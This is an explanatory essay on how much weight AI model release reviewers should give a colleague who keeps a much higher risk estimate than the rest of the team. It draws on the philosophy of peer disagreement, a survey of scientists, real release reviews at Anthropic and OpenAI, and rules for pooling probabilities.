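# How Much Weight a Safety Team Should Give a Dissenting Colleague

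## What the disagreement is about and what giving it weight can mean

Companies that build advanced AI models review each new model for dangerous flaws before releasing it. Staff run tests, argue over the results and make a recommendation, and someone senior decides. Discussion often settles disagreements between reviewers, but not always. Persistent dissent is disagreement that a person maintains after both sides have shared their evidence and reasons, and the team then has to decide how much weight to give it.

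Suppose six equally qualified reviewers ask whether a model has a flaw that would cause severe harm if the company released it. Five put the probability at 1%. The sixth puts it at 30% and doesn't change her estimate after full discussion.

These percentages are credences, meaning the probabilities people give to a claim, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), the word can cover any difference in confidence, even if that use is slightly artificial. The broad use helps here because all six reviewers think the flaw probably isn't there. If the team lead called a yes-or-no vote on whether the model has the flaw, all six would vote no, and nobody would learn about the 30%.

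Something similar happened in a real review. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The company had asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, later saw the questionnaire. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. A colleague who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 30% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an "under 1%" option or letting people write in any percentage.

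### Four things "weight" can mean

A team that says it gave the sixth reviewer's view a lot of weight could mean any of these:

- **Credence.** The team's own probability moves towards 30%.
- **Decision.** The company does something different: it delays, adds safeguards, restricts who gets access, or drops the release.
- **Testing.** The team runs tests that it would otherwise have skipped.
- **Power.** The sixth reviewer can stop the release herself, or take the question to someone more senior.

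Credence and decision are the easiest to separate, because beliefs come in degrees, while most actions are either taken or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a doctor whose colleagues can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but if she spends days thinking about it, she has in effect chosen not to operate. Likewise, a company that holds a model back while its reviewers argue has chosen not to release it for now, whatever anyone believes.

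When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it gave a possibility a lot of weight in its decision but little in its beliefs. It treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that brings extra safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a dissenting reviewer, so this only shows that a company can act on a risk it hasn't accepted as real. A safety team could respond to the sixth reviewer in the same way, by keeping its estimate at 1% and still adding the safeguards.

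The case of Opus 4.6 is slightly different. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research, but called this conclusion more tenuous than for any earlier model. It still prepared the kind of report on the model's sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required. It had promised such reports when it released the previous model, so that compliance with its own policy would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgment. This is a neat way to deal with disagreement, because it matters less which reviewer is right if the company takes the precaution either way.

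The five can also give their colleague's view a good deal of weight in their estimate without changing the decision. Suppose the company would release the model at any probability below 10%. If the five raised their estimate from 1% to 5% out of respect for her, the release would go ahead as before.

The reviewers don't have to agree on how likely the flaw is to test for it. If the sixth reviewer can describe a test that she expects to expose the flaw, the other five can run it while still expecting it to find nothing. How much this helps depends on whether a good test exists. Anthropic relied on the staff survey because Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests, so those tests could no longer help rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Running more of the same tests would not have settled the question, and the company said it might build harder,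 longer ones.

A dissenter's power over the decision is another separate matter. At Anthropic, an internal group called the Alignment Stress Testing team critiques the evidence independently, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide. A critic there is guaranteed a reader but has no veto. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure called non-concurrence, in which an employee formally refuses to agree to a draft document. Its main purpose is to ensure that decision-makers hear, understand and consider the differing view. Under a veto rule, by contrast, the sixth reviewer could block the release without persuading any colleagues.

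### What "equally qualified" requires

The six reviewers in this case are, by assumption, equally qualified. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning that they have roughly the same evidence, competence and care on a question, and so are about equally likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, attentiveness and bias among the relevant factors. Peers needn't match on every one. A reviewer who knows less about the model's training but spent twice as long on the transcripts may be as likely to be right as one who knows more but spent less time.

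You can infer very little of that list from a job title. Two senior researchers can hold the same doctorate and the same grade while one has read the raw logs and the other has read a summary. Anthropic faced this problem when choosing whom to survey. Asking only the heaviest users of the model would have skewed the results towards work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who had barely used the model could hardly have an informed opinion of it. METR's trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people answer such surveys in a calibrated way (meaning that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time). It especially doubted the answers of staff who had spent little time with a model and had to guess how much it could do with better tools.

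Independence is the easiest requirement to overlook, since it concerns how the reviewers relate to each other. Suppose one of the five did the analysis and the other four read it and agreed. Each of the five might still be a peer of the sixth reviewer, but "five against one" would overstate the evidence on the majority's side, because four of those opinions add little to the first. Similarly, if the dissenter's 30% comes from an outside critic's blog post, the team should be weighing the blog post.

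"About as likely to be right" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *likelihood peer*, whom I expect to judge the question correctly as often as I do, from a *conditional peer*, who I think is as likely as I am to be right if we turn out to disagree. In its example, I may think Taylor knows as much about global warming as I do, but also think that if she denied it was happening, there would be a 95% chance that she was the one who was wrong. She is then my likelihood peer but not my conditional peer. Two mathematics students are conditional peers if their shared record shows that, when their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%. Neither has grounds to favour their own answer when they next disagree.

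The five reviewers could therefore say, sincerely, that their colleague is as good as they are and that her 30% must be a mistake. Sometimes they will be right. But a majority can dismiss any dissenter this way, by treating the disagreement itself as proof that she wasn't a peer. One safeguard is to decide in advance whether she is a peer. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, emphasizes each party's position before the disagreement. A record like the students' would be better still, but safety reviewers will seldom have one for rare, severe harms. Philosophers also dispute whether the five should revise their estimates even for a peer.

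People do seem to discount dissenters. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists, students and university alumni. Climate scientists were more inclined than astrophysicists to doubt that an expert who rejects the dominant view is as well informed as other experts. Only the astrophysicists, on average, leaned towards becoming less confident when equally informed people disagreed with them. The researchers suggest that this is because climate scientists meet many ideological pundits posing as experts, and because cosmic-ray physics has bigger gaps in its data. The survey measured attitudes, and the same people may behave differently in a meeting. Still, the difference between the fields suggests that specialists' readiness to discount a dissenter depends partly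 on the dissenters they are used to.

### Facts, acceptable risk and broken rules

Before deciding how far to move, the five need to know what they and the sixth reviewer disagree about. Her 30% is an estimate of the probability that the flaw exists. But she could lower it to 1% and still object that a 1% chance of severe harm is too high. Or she could object that the company's policy requires a safeguard that nobody has installed. Release reviews contain all three kinds of dispute.

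Staff in the Opus 4.6 survey disagreed partly over facts and partly over what the question meant. Of the 16 staff, 11 thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought it already could. In principle, somebody could test whether the model can do this. But when Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, it found that some had been forecasting an easier or different threshold.

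Reviewers who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low given our current mitigations". Two reviewers could accept every estimate behind that conclusion and still differ over whether the risk is low enough. The Opus 4.6 card leaves a similar question open. For a model that crosses the research-automation threshold, the company must explain how it has reduced certain risks to "acceptable levels", but no test result can establish which level is acceptable. If the sixth reviewer disagrees with her colleagues only about that level, her dissent gives them reason to ask who is entitled to set the limit rather than to revise their probabilities.

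The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a rule required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The group argued that "High" cyber risk triggers safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety work, and that OpenAI seemed not to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the group Encode, responded that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The dispute also had legal stakes because California's SB 53,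 in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, citing indirect tests and expert judgment, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews safety evidence and advises the company's leadership. Nolan writes that OpenAI also conceded it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So a critic who lost the argument over the wording could still have a reasonable objection on the facts. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

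One way to untangle such mixtures is to look for the point that, if settled, would resolve the other differences. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to do this for arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorting the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, opponents mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ on questions such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The researchers expect evidence to help with causal disputes and negotiation to help with disputes over values.

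This evidence comes from podcast guests rather than a release team, and the method captures only the reasoning that people express, but two of the findings are still useful for the six reviewers. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and values unstated, compared with under 10% of their factual claims, so the reviewers may disagree about something nobody has stated. Koçak and colleagues also note that opposing experts in an earlier project converged little after months of structured discussion, even though they differed mainly over forecasts and causes. The sixth reviewer's refusal to change her mind is therefore poor evidence that her disagreement is about values.

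### Unheard colleagues and whistleblowers

A colleague's dissent is persistent only if it remains after the two sides have discussed it. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its later model Claude Mythos Preview, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one this time. We therefore don't know whether the one respondent was a persistent dissenter or had misread the question.

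The Opus 4.6 conversations are a weak basis for guessing. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so any misunderstanding that made an answer imply lower risk went uncorrected. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although it saw no reason in the summaries it received to think the pressure was strong here. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. A final tally also doesn't distinguish a colleague who has changed her mind from one who gives way because she is tired of arguing.

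The NRC builds the distinction into its procedures. Employees are to discuss differing views with their supervisors first, which the agency expects to resolve most issues. For the rest, they can use the formal non-concurrence process while a document is still in draft, or file a differing professional opinion (DPO) once the agency has established a position. The NRC says a DPO may concern technical, legal or policy issues, categories that fit the three kinds of dispute above fairly well. In its directive on DPOs, the NRC (2015) refers to a "conscientious" judgment that differs from an established view, which does not imply that anyone has behaved badly.

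A whistleblower claims that someone has behaved badly, for example that a manager hid a result or that the company broke the law. The NRC has a separate directive for allegations about the activities it regulates. It requires staff, where they can, to protect the identities of people who make them, so that employers don't retaliate and co-workers don't shun them. The sixth reviewer's colleagues, by contrast, know who she is and what she thinks, and she can regard all five of them as honest and careful but mistaken. She could also become a whistleblower if she came to believe that the company had knowingly released the model in breach of its published framework. The team would then have to investigate her accusation and still decide how much weight to give her 30%.

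## Philosophical arguments about disagreement between equals

Philosophers mostly discuss disagreements between two people who have no release to decide on, which is a simpler problem than the six reviewers face. Conciliationists hold that when you disagree with a peer, you should move your confidence in the claim substantially towards the peer's, while defenders of the steadfast view hold that you may sometimes leave it unchanged. The choice between these views matters more for the five reviewers who disagree with the lone dissenter than for the dissenter herself, who should move towards their view on almost any theory.

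### The case for moving towards a peer

The best-known example is in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007). Five people agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. You do the sum in your head and get $43 each. Your friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more wine, and she is as sure of her answer as you are of yours. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in $43 and consider the two answers about equally likely.

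His argument applies to far more than arithmetic:

1. Before doing the sum, you think that if the two of you get different answers, you are as likely as she is to be the one who slipped.
2. You also know in advance that, if this happens, your own working will seem right to you.
3. So when it does happen, you learn nothing new about who slipped from the fact that your working seems right.
4. You should therefore still think that you are equally likely to be wrong, and move your credence towards hers.

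Critics mostly attack the third step. Christensen supports it with the independence principle, under which you can't rely on the disputed reasoning to explain why a peer disagrees with you. For example, you can't argue that she must have slipped because the answer is $43. But you can discount a friend's opinion of her own child's violin playing, because you knew before you heard the child play that parents overrate their children.

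The principle doesn't allow the five reviewers to argue that the logs show almost no sign of a flaw and so their colleague must have misread them, though this is the most natural argument for them to make. They could say that she read only half the logs, or that she predicted severe flaws in the last ten models and nobody found any. The same restriction applies to her, so she can't treat her colleagues' missing what she takes to be a flaw as evidence that they are careless.

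If your friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, you can ignore her. This looks like an exception to the principle, but Christensen argues that it fits. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and you have good reason to think that she didn't check. The weight you give each answer should depend on the kind of reasoning behind it, not just on how sure you feel.

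He makes the same point with a lottery of a million tickets. You are almost certain that your friend's ticket lost, and when you add up its numbers, you find that it did. She adds them up and says that it won. Unless she's joking, you should become much less confident, because she is as good at adding as you are. Similarly, being 99% sure that there is no flaw doesn't by itself entitle the five reviewers to dismiss someone who used the same methods on the same logs.

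Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls his version the equal weight view and supports it by asking what would follow if it were false. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You start out thinking that you are equally good at it, and nobody tells you the results. If you were justified in being 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, which would be strong evidence that you are the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that you could discover your superiority just by comparing your answers with hers, even if you really are better.

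Richard Feldman, another early conciliationist, concluded that both sides should suspend judgment. Kelly quotes him in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* as writing that an honest description of such a case "acknowledges its symmetry". Feldman's advice works when one person believes a claim and the other disbelieves it. Kelly points out that it works badly when two theists meet one atheist, since suspending judgment would give the atheist as much weight as both theists together. It would work even worse for the six reviewers, because suspending judgment would mean a credence of 50%, which is higher than any of them thinks reasonable.

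The simplest way to give all six reviewers equal weight is to average their credences, which gives (5 × 1% + 30%) ÷ 6, or about 5.8%. The five would raise their estimates nearly sixfold, and the sixth would cut hers by about four-fifths. This average is a useful benchmark, but Elga warns that his view doesn't in general come down to averaging. He thinks the weight you give your own answer should depend on how likely you would have thought yourself to be right, before thinking the question through, in the kind of disagreement that actually arose. If you knew that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather, and it was hot, you can favour your own answer.

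The equal weight view seems to require suspending judgment on most of politics and philosophy, because clever people disagree about so much of both. Elga avoids this by narrowing who counts as a peer. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on it as she is.

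This is uncomfortable for a safety team because a reviewer who disagrees with her colleagues about how models learn to deceive and how much tests reveal might notice something they would miss, but is also the person they could most easily decline to treat as a peer. Elga accepts that in practice his view favours advisers who think as you do, but adds that most people would still have to defer much more than they now do. Betts (2023) argues in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* that a good judge of peerhood is hard to find, which is another reason to settle who is a peer before the argument starts.

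### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly's main objection is that all this leaves out what the logs support. He first argued, in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, that what each person may reasonably believe typically depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. Suppose the logs support 1%, so the sixth reviewer has misjudged them. On this view, the five may stay at 1% and she should join them. If the logs instead support 30%, she may stay at 30% and all five should move.

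Christensen replies by adding more people to the dinner example. Seventeen people who are excellent at mental arithmetic all calculate that each share of the bill is $45, and you get $43. He argues that it would be irrational to stay fully confident in your answer, even if it turned out to be correct. He also imagines a doctor who has just calculated a patient's dose when she learns that somebody earlier gave her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She should ask a colleague to check the dose, even if she is among the 1% who still get them right.

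Both examples involve higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. A peer's disagreement is also higher-order evidence. Like any evidence, it can mislead you, and you can't tell from your own perspective when it does. *More Hope for Conciliationism* separates the debate about peers from the broader question of whether higher-order evidence should change your credence in the disputed claim. It concludes that the broader question is still unsettled, but that if the answer is yes, conciliationism probably follows.

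Kelly later accepted part of the conciliationist case. He imagines a mathematician who finds a proof of a well-known conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues separately, and each declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. But he still denies that the original evidence becomes irrelevant. On his total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the shared evidence and who believes what.

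Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20% in some claim, and you say 20% while your peer says 80%. If you give each other equal weight, you both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who got it right should move exactly as far as the person who got it wrong. He then imagines two people who both misread evidence that supports 30%. One says 70% and the other 90%, so they settle on 80%. According to the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable credence for both, although neither had a good reason for a credence that high.

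Conciliationists could respond that splitting the difference corrects only for the disagreement, and that people remain responsible for their earlier mistakes. Kelly answers that, on this view, if you start at 20% and your peer starts at 80%, you would both end with the same credence on the same evidence, yet only you would be reasonable. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues instead that giving equal weight is itself a way of respecting the total evidence. It defends this fully for someone whose initial credence was right, but only tentatively for someone whose initial credence was wrong.

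Kelly's view seems to be the better account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it is harder to use in a meeting. If the logs clearly support 1%, the five should move up a little, though probably not as far as 5.8%. If the logs support 30%, the five should finish well above 1%, and the sixth reviewer has less reason to come down. But each side already thinks the logs support its own number. Kelly's view gives the team, at most, a reason to keep rereading the logs together instead of treating the six numbers as all its evidence.

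### Confidence and the first-person view

Jennifer Lackey, in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance* (2010), argues that how much weight you should give aеqual's disagreement depends on how confident you are entitled to be. In one of her examples, a colleague seriously denies that two plus two is four. You are highly and justifiably confident that it is. You also know that you aren't joking, drunk or hallucinating, which Lackey calls personal information, and you can't be as sure of this about him. So you can reasonably conclude that something has gone wrong with him. Where your justified confidence starts out lower, Lackey thinks you should revise your belief substantially.

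Christensen allows that you often know you studied a question carefully and felt alert, while you can only guess how hard somebody else thought about it. A reviewer who read every transcript and can't tell whether her colleagues skimmed them therefore has some reason to favour her own estimate. But she and her colleagues can remove much of that asymmetry by asking each other. And no reviewer's estimate of a rare flaw in a large AI model deserves the confidence people have that two plus two is four. So on Lackey's view, all six reviewers should probably revise their estimates.

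David Enoch argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that while making up your mind, you can't treat yourself as an instrument with a known error rate, as you can your friend. You have to use your own judgment to weigh anything, including her record. When you conclude that she is wrong about the bill, your reason is that the shares come to $43, not that $43 is your answer. Enoch thinks that what you see as her mistake can give you a reason to trust her somewhat less.

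Christensen had already answered a similar argument. He agrees that when a peer reaches what looks like the wrong answer, you gain some evidence that she made a mistake, but he argues that you gain just as much evidence that you did. If your watch shows 4:10 and your friend's identical watch shows 4:20, you should trust both watches less, no matter which one is yours. He accepts that people, unlike watches, must think from their own point of view. But people accept correction from friends they consider smarter, so having a point of view can't prevent them from learning from equals.

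Enoch's argument is also available to all six reviewers. Each can look at the transcripts, judge that the other side has misread them, and trust the other side a little less. That may make a standoff more excusable, but it doesn't help the team resolve it.

Someone who hasn't read the transcripts can't use the argument. Kelly considers a third party who knows only that one of two equally well-informed people puts a probability at 20% and the other puts it at 80%. He thinks 50% would be at least as reasonable for this outsider as any other number. An executive who gets a one-page summary of the review is in nearly the same position. So even if the five reviewers can justify staying near 1%, the executive may have to give their colleague more weight than they do.

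### What five against one adds

Most of these arguments start with one person on each side, but the number of people matters on nearly every view. Elga says that someone with 99 peers on a question should count her own careful thought as only a hundredth of the total, if the 99 really worked independently. He compares this to a result associated with the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, that a large majority is very likely to be right if each member of the group judges independently and is more likely than not to be right.

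A simplified calculation shows how strong the majority's evidence can be. Suppose five reviewers say there is no flaw and one says there is. Assume that both answers start out equally likely and that each reviewer independently gets such questions right 80% of the time. Each "no" then multiplies the odds against a flaw by 4, and the one "yes" divides them by 4, so the final odds against a flaw are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 256 to 1. Someone in the minority would need a very good reason to keep disagreeing.

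If four of the five only read the fifth's analysis and agreed with it, there is really one opinion on each side, and the odds are even. Averaging the dissenter's 30% with a single 1% gives 15.5%, instead of the 5.8% from averaging it with five independent estimates of 1%. With a release threshold of 10%, the company would release the model if all five had reviewed it independently, but not if four had only read the fifth's analysis. Statisticians have formulas for the cases in between, which describe most real teams.

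Philosophers on both sides account for independence. Elga says that extending his view to many peers requires considering how independently they reached their conclusions. Kelly's mathematician consults her colleagues one at a time, taking care that they don't influence each other. Safety reviewers who have spent a week discussing the same logs have lost much of this independence. A team that wants to know how many independent opinions it has should therefore ask for estimates before the discussion starts.

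The sixth reviewer should therefore lower her estimate if her colleagues worked separately, unless she knows something they don't. The main exception is the strict right-reasons view, which Kelly no longer holds. The five have reason to change their estimates less because they are in the majority, but only to the extent that they became confident independently.

### Reasons why she might not have changed her mind

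The sixth reviewer is still at 30% after a full discussion, which is hard to interpret. She may have private evidence. In Feldman's example, two people look across the same university quad, and one sees the dean while the other sees nobody. Each can report what he sees but can't share the experience itself. A reviewer who has spent hundreds of hours with a model might similarly notice that its answers look evasive without being able to say exactly why.

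The philosopher Peter van Inwagen appeals to something like this when he keeps his political and philosophical views even though able opponents disagree. He is inclined to think that he has "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. Christensen objects that van Inwagen offers no evidence of the insight apart from the disagreement itself. The sixth reviewer could offer better evidence if she had a record of hunches that later tests confirmed.

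She may also have started from a different prior, meaning the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. Or she may weigh the same evidence differently. In one of Christensen's cases, two doctors are considering two theories of a patient's illness, one simpler and the other a slightly better fit to the data. One doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler theory 65%, while her colleague cares more about fit and gives it 35%. Sharing facts won't resolve their disagreement, because they already have the same facts.

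Whether both doctors can be reasonable depends on the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Kelly rejects it. If one person says 70% and another says slightly less, and both figures are reasonable, he sees no reason for either to change their estimate. Christensen finds uniqueness attractive but doesn't think his case depends on it. He doubts that a doctor could order the excruciating treatment that the simpler theory calls for while admitting that her colleague's opposite view was just as well supported. He also says that even if a range of credences is reasonable, a big enough gap between two people is a sign that at least one of them is outside it. The gap between 1% and 30% looks big enough to be such a sign.

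The dissenting colleague may just be stubborn, but so may the five who disagree with her, if they haven't changed their views either. Christensen describes two forecasters who disagree and both refuse to revise their views. The one who misread the weather data has made two mistakes, misreading the data and ignoring a peer, while the one who read it correctly has still ignored a peer.

People who work in science don't regard stubbornness as the main cause of lasting disagreement. In their survey, Beebe and colleagues also asked how important various factors were in creating disagreements and keeping them going. The students and alumni answered about climate science, and the astrophysicists about cosmic rays. These are some of the average answers, on a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important):

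| Suggested cause | Climate scientists | Climate policy experts | Students | Alumni | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are less well informed | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Different starting points or assumptions | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| The right data are hard to get | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Political ideology | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Stubbornness or closed-mindedness | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

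Every group rated different starting points well above stubbornness as an explanation for disagreement. Students and alumni were more inclined than the climate experts to blame ideology and, by a wider margin, money. The students and alumni came from one Irish and one American university, so their answers are weak evidence about the public as a whole. The 99 astrophysicists are a small sample, but they make up a good share of the few hundred people in their field.

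The survey also included a question about whether two equally well-informed experts could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same data. On a scale from 1 to 7, climate scientists averaged 3.6 and astrophysicists 4.8. Respondents who accepted this possibility were slightly more likely to say that disagreement lowers their own confidence (a correlation of 0.18). The philosophical debate might lead you to expect the opposite, since Kelly uses the same possibility to argue that people may stand firm. Perhaps people who think the data leave room for other readings are less sure of their own. The correlation is weak, and the survey can't show why it exists.

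The team should ask the sixth reviewer what she noticed, what she would have guessed before reading the logs, and what test result would lower her estimate. If she can't think of one, it's more likely that she is being stubborn. The team should also ask whether she has already adjusted her estimate for her colleagues' opinions. If she lowered it from 60% to 30% out of respect for them, averaging her 30% with their estimates would count their opinions twice.

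### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Conciliationism can undermine itself. Many able philosophers have studied the arguments for it and rejected them. If they are the conciliationist's peers, then by her own theory she should become much less confident in it, and with enough opponents she might have to give it up. Kelly doesn't face this problem. In *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, he admits that he finds it unsettling when people he respects disagree with him about disagreement, but he denies that this gives him a good reason to doubt his view.

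Christensen mostly accepts the consequence. He wrote in 2007 that he ought to become less confident in his paper if half of his peers read it carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think they were the ones missing something. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was less confident than he would be if all the excellent people in his field agreed, but admitted he was still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

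Elga gives a more radical reply in *How to Disagree About How to Disagree* (2010). He concedes that a conciliatory rule that covers every subject, including itself, is incoherent, because it can require someone to follow both it and a rival rule. He compares it to a consumer magazine that also reviews consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also recommends trusting a rival that prefers another, readers can't follow all of its advice. To be consistent, the magazine has to rank itself first. Elga concludes that conciliationists should be conciliatory about everything except their own rule for handling disagreement. He argues that this is not special pleading, because any fundamental rule for forming beliefs needs the same exemption.

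That explains why the rule has to exempt itself if it is correct, but it gives a critic no new reason to think the rule is correct. The six reviewers can leave this unresolved. They disagree about a model, not the theory of disagreement, and the restaurant case remains persuasive even if conciliationism fails as a completely general theory. A team that doubts the theory might reasonably move less than the full distance to 5.8%, but it would need a much stronger argument to stay at exactly 1%.

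### Keeping a minority hypothesis alive

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1990s that a scientific community often does best when its members divide their efforts between rival approaches, even if everyone agrees on which one is most promising. The first person to work on a neglected alternative may add much more than the sixth person to work on the favourite. If all the scientists pursued the theory they thought most likely, nobody would work on the others.

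Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses computer simulations to show how this can go wrong. Simulated scientists choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, they use whichever treatment they think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. So if the new treatment is better but happens to produce bad results early on, everybody can abandon it, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

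This happened more often when every scientist saw everyone else's results. Groups in which each member saw only two neighbours' results took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better treatment, because one scientist's unlucky results didn't put everyone off it at once. In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial opinions could have a similar benefit, since stubborn scientists kept testing an option that others had dropped. But combining strong opinions with sparse communication did harm, because the group could stay divided for too long.

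Zollman's real-life example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers lost interest in it after a large study in 1954 failed to find any bacteria, and took it up again only decades later, when it turned out to be largely correct.

The results of these simple models depend on their settings. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two options are close together and each round produces little data. Tests for rare flaws in AI models may well be hard in this way. But the simulated scientists get stuck because they test only the option they think is better, whereas a real team can assign someone to test a hypothesis that most members think is false, so it would be rash to conclude that reviewers should hide their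 results from each other.

Someone can also defend a hypothesis for the group's sake without believing it. Christensen, citing Kitcher, grants that inquiry may go better when people have irrational confidence in their pet theories, since they may work harder, but he denies that this makes the confidence rational. Buchak goes further in the dissenter's favour in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement*. She argues that disagreement with peers does shift the evidence, but that for certain kinds of claims you should keep your belief anyway, even if the new evidence wouldn't lead you to adopt it afresh. This may suit someone's deepest commitments, but it is a poor fit for a risk estimate, because other people will use the estimate to decide whether to release a model.

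All five groups in the survey leaned towards agreeing that disagreement can be good for a field, from 4.4 out of 7 among students to 5.5 among astrophysicists.

The sixth reviewer could therefore tell her colleagues that she now puts the probability of the flaw at 6% and still wants to spend the next month looking for it. The team can use the 6% when it decides on the release and her arguments when it decides what to test. This only works if she can get time for her tests without overstating her confidence. If the team funds only concerns that people consider 30% likely, she has a reason to keep reporting 30%.

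## Combining probabilities and deciding when errors have unequal costs

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. Five of the team's six reviewers estimate 1% and one estimates 30%, and the common pooling rules give results from 1% to 5.8%, which is the average. If the company would delay the release at 3%, the choice of rule determines whether it does.

Unlike conciliationism, pooling doesn't require any reviewer to change her own estimate. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that pooling usually starts once the members of a group have given their reasons, revised their estimates and don't want to revise them further. The pooled figure is meant to represent the group's opinion, so the team can base its decision on it while the sixth reviewer stays at 30% and the others at 1%.

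### Averages, odds and medians

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, this gives the 5.8%. It is the right calculation if one of the six has the correct probability and you have no idea which one.

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms instead. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds o are p ÷ (1 − p):

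pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

A probability of 1% means odds of 0.0101, and 30% means odds of 0.43. Multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root gives 0.0189, which is a probability of 1.9%. This rule is suitable when everyone is estimating the same quantity and people are as likely to double the true odds as to halve them.

The median is simply the middle estimate, which is 1% here. It assumes that an extreme estimate is probably a mistake.

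Each rule has a weakness. If all five reviewers lowered their estimates from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold change, the average would fall only from 5.8% to 5.0%. The geometric mean is too sensitive to low estimates. If one of the five said 0.0001% instead of 1%, it would fall from 1.9% to 0.4%, and if one said 0%, it would be zero whatever the others said. One overconfident reviewer could therefore cancel a colleague's warning. The median would be 1% whether the sixth reviewer said 2% or 99%, so it is little better than the yes-or-no vote.

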